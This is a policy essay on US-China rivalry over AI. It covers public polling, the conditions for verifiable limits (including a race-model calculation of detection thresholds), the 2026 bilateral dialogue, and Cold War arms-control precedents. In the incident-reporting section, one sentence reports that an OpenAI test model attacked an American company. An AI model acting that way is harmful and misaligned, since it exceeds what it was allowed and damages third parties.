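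*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were more likely to support military AI. So were people who saw greater risks in AI, perhaps because they thought their country needed a dangerous technology if others had it. These are associations, so they can't show whether hawkish language would change anyone's mind.

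Responses to ordinary polls seem to depend heavily on whether the question mentions falling behind. An AP-NORC poll this October found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. About 80 percent said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split when a Politico poll in September asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The two polls used different questions and samples, so comparing them suggests that mentioning a rival has a considerable effect but can't measure it.

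Respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, favoured slowing AI development, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Both are possible only if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough that the United States can give up some of it.

Advocacy groups have found clearer majorities for caution. In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower development, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. A poll this March for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists who want limits on AI, found that guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China,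 survey finds*). Both sponsors wanted these answers, and few people would say they oppose a careful approach, but the independent AP-NORC poll also found that far more people give priority to human control than to competing with China.

Chinese people seem to want rules as well. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found support for regulating AI highest in China, Britain and the United States. The Chinese result could partly reflect caution, since regulating AI is government policy there and respondents may be wary of criticising it. American support is harder to explain that way, since the president has mostly resisted such rules.

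## Whether rivals can agree on limits

Americans who want to slow AI down without falling behind China could do so if both countries accepted the same limits. The two governments began talking about AI risks this year but have agreed on very little.

### What an agreement would need

Two rival governments must fear the same event before either will give anything up to prevent it. They also have to state a limit clearly enough that both can tell when either has crossed it. Each needs a way to check on the other, and a government that breaks the limit must lose more than it gains.

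Published weights make the shared danger greater. A criminal can use a Chinese model that is good at hacking to attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. But Chinese laboratories release strong models to everybody, so applying this aim literally would end open release of the strongest ones.

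Published weights also make a limit easier to state and check. If the two governments agreed that nobody should publish a model above a certain score on a hacking test, each could download the other side's models and run the test itself. British and American institutes did roughly this with Kimi K3. The method doesn't work for private models, though. American officials can examine most of China's best models, but Chinese officials can reach the best American ones only through a filtered interface, if at all. China would probably want another way to inspect those models before accepting such a rule.

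Published weights cause the most trouble after a laboratory breaks a limit. A government caught with a forbidden missile can destroy it, but a laboratory can't destroy copies of a model that other people hold. The limit therefore has to apply before release, and a penalty such as losing access to chips can only discourage the next breach.

A small extension of the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows how these conditions depend on hostility. Suppose both teams promise to take full precautions. The leader wins anyway, so only the follower is tempted to cheat. With *e* for enmity, the follower's possible results are:

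- keeping the promise: 1 − *e*
- cheating without getting caught: 1 − lead
- getting caught in time, so that both teams go back to racing: (lead/*e*) × (1 − *e*)

The follower keeps its promise if the chance of getting caught is at least *e*, the enmity. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it gets 0.5 if it keeps the promise, 0.8 if it cheats undetected and 0.2 if it is caught, so a 50 percent chance of detection is just enough. At an enmity of 0.8 the chance has to be 80 percent, and at 1 detection has to be certain. If the lead is larger than the enmity, both teams are already careful without an agreement. An extra penalty of 0.2 for getting caught lowers the required chance at an enmity of 0.5 to 38 percent.

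A hostile follower needs much closer inspection than a mildly hostile one, but hostile governments are usually the least willing to let inspectors in.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They announced no way to verify compliance. Little further cooperation followed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

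Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, advised the two governments to discuss chip exports separately from AI to improve the atmosphere. The governments assigned the AI talks to their trade negotiators, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The two delegations met in New York on 20 September, where the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counts this meeting as the first AI dialogue.

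At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House writes "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, wherever Beijing writes "AI", and it promises another exchange "by November 2026" where Beijing promises one "in November 2026". Because the administration treats the dialogue as new, some reports describe the November session as the first.

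On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News then reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. As of 5 December there seems to be no public report that the session took place. The officials may have met quietly, but they would probably have announced any important agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

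The year's most concrete result came from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese account says Xi called for both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but doesn't mention limits on military systems.

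Nobody has explained what counts as a major operation either. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. An army could meet the looser standard while letting software choose every target, so for now the agreement states a shared opinion without setting a limit.

### The calls to slow down

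People at the American laboratories have asked for ways to slow or limit AI development, as well as talks. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked Washington to back an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training runs, though he opposes a general pause. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders proposed on 30 November that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability.

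The Trump administration refused to slow down because China wasn't slowing down, and China rejected a coordinated slowdown too. Kendra Schaefer recounts on the Trivium China Podcast that Global Times questioned Amodei's motives and China Daily published an opinion piece calling his letter a "self-serving bid for profit". An engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by NDTV Profit.

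The charge of self-interest is partly fair, because a slowdown that bound everyone equally would protect Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead. But Amodei has asked for rules that would restrict Anthropic whatever China does. DeepSeek also has an interest, because it built its following on open weights. The engineer's distrust still matters in practice, because he would have to accept that companies selling access to closed models were asking for restraint in good faith.

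Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem, so she doesn't read its response as indifference. Around the same time, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that dealt with some of the dangers Amodei fears and indirectly criticised American laboratories as hypocritical. Schaefer also says Beijing is planning a good deal of AI regulation. For example, the commerce ministry has drafted licences for exporting the largest models, and the standards body is writing rules on open release.

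Beijing doesn't need American consent to enforce rules on its own AI companies. If each government restrained its laboratories for its own reasons, the result could resemble an agreement without either side trusting the other. But each could drop its rules at any time, and would be tempted to if the other side pulled ahead.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

The United States and China have tried to limit harmful use of computers before. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. Relations were poor. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had just taken the records of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office, and Obama's staff had prepared sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate shortly before his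 own visit, so the threat of sanctions probably did more than goodwill to produce the agreement.

The evidence on how far China kept the agreement is mixed. The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen steeply, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye connected it partly to Xi's reorganisation of the army and to American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that attacks had dropped dramatically after the agreement but that China had gone well beyond its bounds. A month later the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with stealing data from dozens of companies.

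The agreement probably reduced theft for two or three years, or at least discouraged the army from resuming it, before intelligence officers and their contractors took over much of the work. Relations got much worse in 2018 as the trade war began. This timing suggests that threats can bring rivals to an agreement, but that it needs continued pressure or benefits to last.

The 2015 limit was also hard to check because it depended on purpose. Stealing an aircraft design for a manufacturer broke the agreement, but a break-in that looked the same could be ordinary spying for the air force. A rule against using AI models for attacks could fail in the same way, because enforcing it would require proof of who was responsible and why. Testers can, however, measure whether a published model is capable of carrying out an attack.

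### Arms control between adversaries

The United States and the Soviet Union signed most of their important arms agreements while each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. In May 1972 President Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and two weeks later flew to Moscow to sign a freeze on missile launchers. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty in 1987 that led the two countries to destroy 2,692 missiles. The two countries didn't need friendly relations to agree on limits, but it was very useful for each to be able to check that the other was complying.

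In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. They left out underground tests because Moscow would accept only two or three inspections a year on its territory and Washington wanted seven. The 1972 freeze covered missile launchers because satellites could count them. The same year, governments banned biological weapons without providing for any inspections. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

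Publishing weights resembles a nuclear test in the atmosphere, since outsiders can detect it and nobody can undo its effects. Training a model in secret is more like an underground test or a hidden biological laboratory. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Outsiders may be able to find a large data centre from its power supply, but they can't see whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' queries.

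The weaker side is also unlikely to accept a ceiling. The 1972 agreement froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, so Moscow signed only after it had caught up in numbers. China has long refused to negotiate joint nuclear cuts with Washington and Moscow because its arsenal is much smaller, and a cap on compute or training runs would require it to accept a permanent disadvantage in AI too. *No winners in nuclear war* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026 with no successor. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the three leaders declared in Shenzhen that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war, but set no timetable for talks on the risks.

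The Cold War also produced rules of behaviour that did not limit either side's weapons. In 1972, American and Soviet officers agreed on how their ships should behave when they met at sea, and the American and Chinese armed forces now have similar arrangements. The two sides met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review a year under their rules for encounters in the air and at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These arrangements have survived quarrels over Taiwan and trade, probably because neither side gains from an accidental collision.

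### The likeliest limits

Nuclear command is the easiest area to limit, because the two countries have already agreed on the principle of human control. Neither can inspect the other's launch systems, but each has little reason to cheat, because letting software launch missiles would endanger its own country. Rendall and colleagues are less confident. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating retaliation, and warn that a weaker state that was losing ground might want something similar. Limits on ordinary military decisions are much harder to agree on, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to a faster one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries.

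**Incident reporting** comes next. It requires little of either side, and both governments have promised a channel, but they still have to decide what counts as an incident. For example, OpenAI's test model attacked an American company in July, and it isn't clear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing. A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments also have reason to hide embarrassing accidents. Published weights help a little here, because both governments can study a published model that someone uses in an attack.

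**Biological weapons** are probably the best subject for a limit on AI models. An engineered disease could spread to both countries, and both have signed the 1972 ban. Bessent lists the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible subject for the dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The governments could agree that laboratories must test models for these capabilities before publishing the weights. Each government could also run its own tests on the other's published models and report only the results, so neither would have to reveal its test questions, which might be dangerous. This would catch a careless laboratory, but it wouldn't stop a secret state programme.

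**Pre-release testing** of all strong models would do the most good for open weights, because a laboratory can still decide against release at that stage. Abiri argued in a Caixin article on 24 November that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before release. The exchange of test methods that Bessent expects seems achievable. A binding requirement seems unlikely under Trump, who opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Washington would also be asking Chinese laboratories to do something it doesn't require of American ones.

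### What the word "enemy" changes

The United States and the Soviet Union weren't enemies in the strict sense, because each accepted the other becoming safer as long as it became safer too. American officials seem to be treating China the same way. On the day Bessent announced the Shenzhen agreement, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, says the United States is not "pursuing the strangulation of China", but it insists on a favourable balance of power in the region (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, The Korea Times, 2026).

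Hostile language probably hurts the chances of an agreement more in domestic politics than in negotiations. President Carter signed a second treaty with the Soviet Union limiting nuclear launchers in 1979, but stopped seeking Senate approval after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both countries largely kept to it for several years anyway. The Korea Times reports that a US-Chinese memorandum on preventing military accidents, which carries far less risk than sharing AI tests, is moving slowly because American officials disagree about it. A senator who has told voters that China is an enemy would find it hard to vote for even a narrow treaty with Beijing. Unwritten agreements between presidents don't need a Senate vote, but a later president can ignore them.

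American chip controls may matter more to Beijing than the words Americans use to describe China. A China Daily editorial on 12 November supported the AI dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports. The same officials handle AI and trade, so a dispute over either could stop talks on both. The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia.
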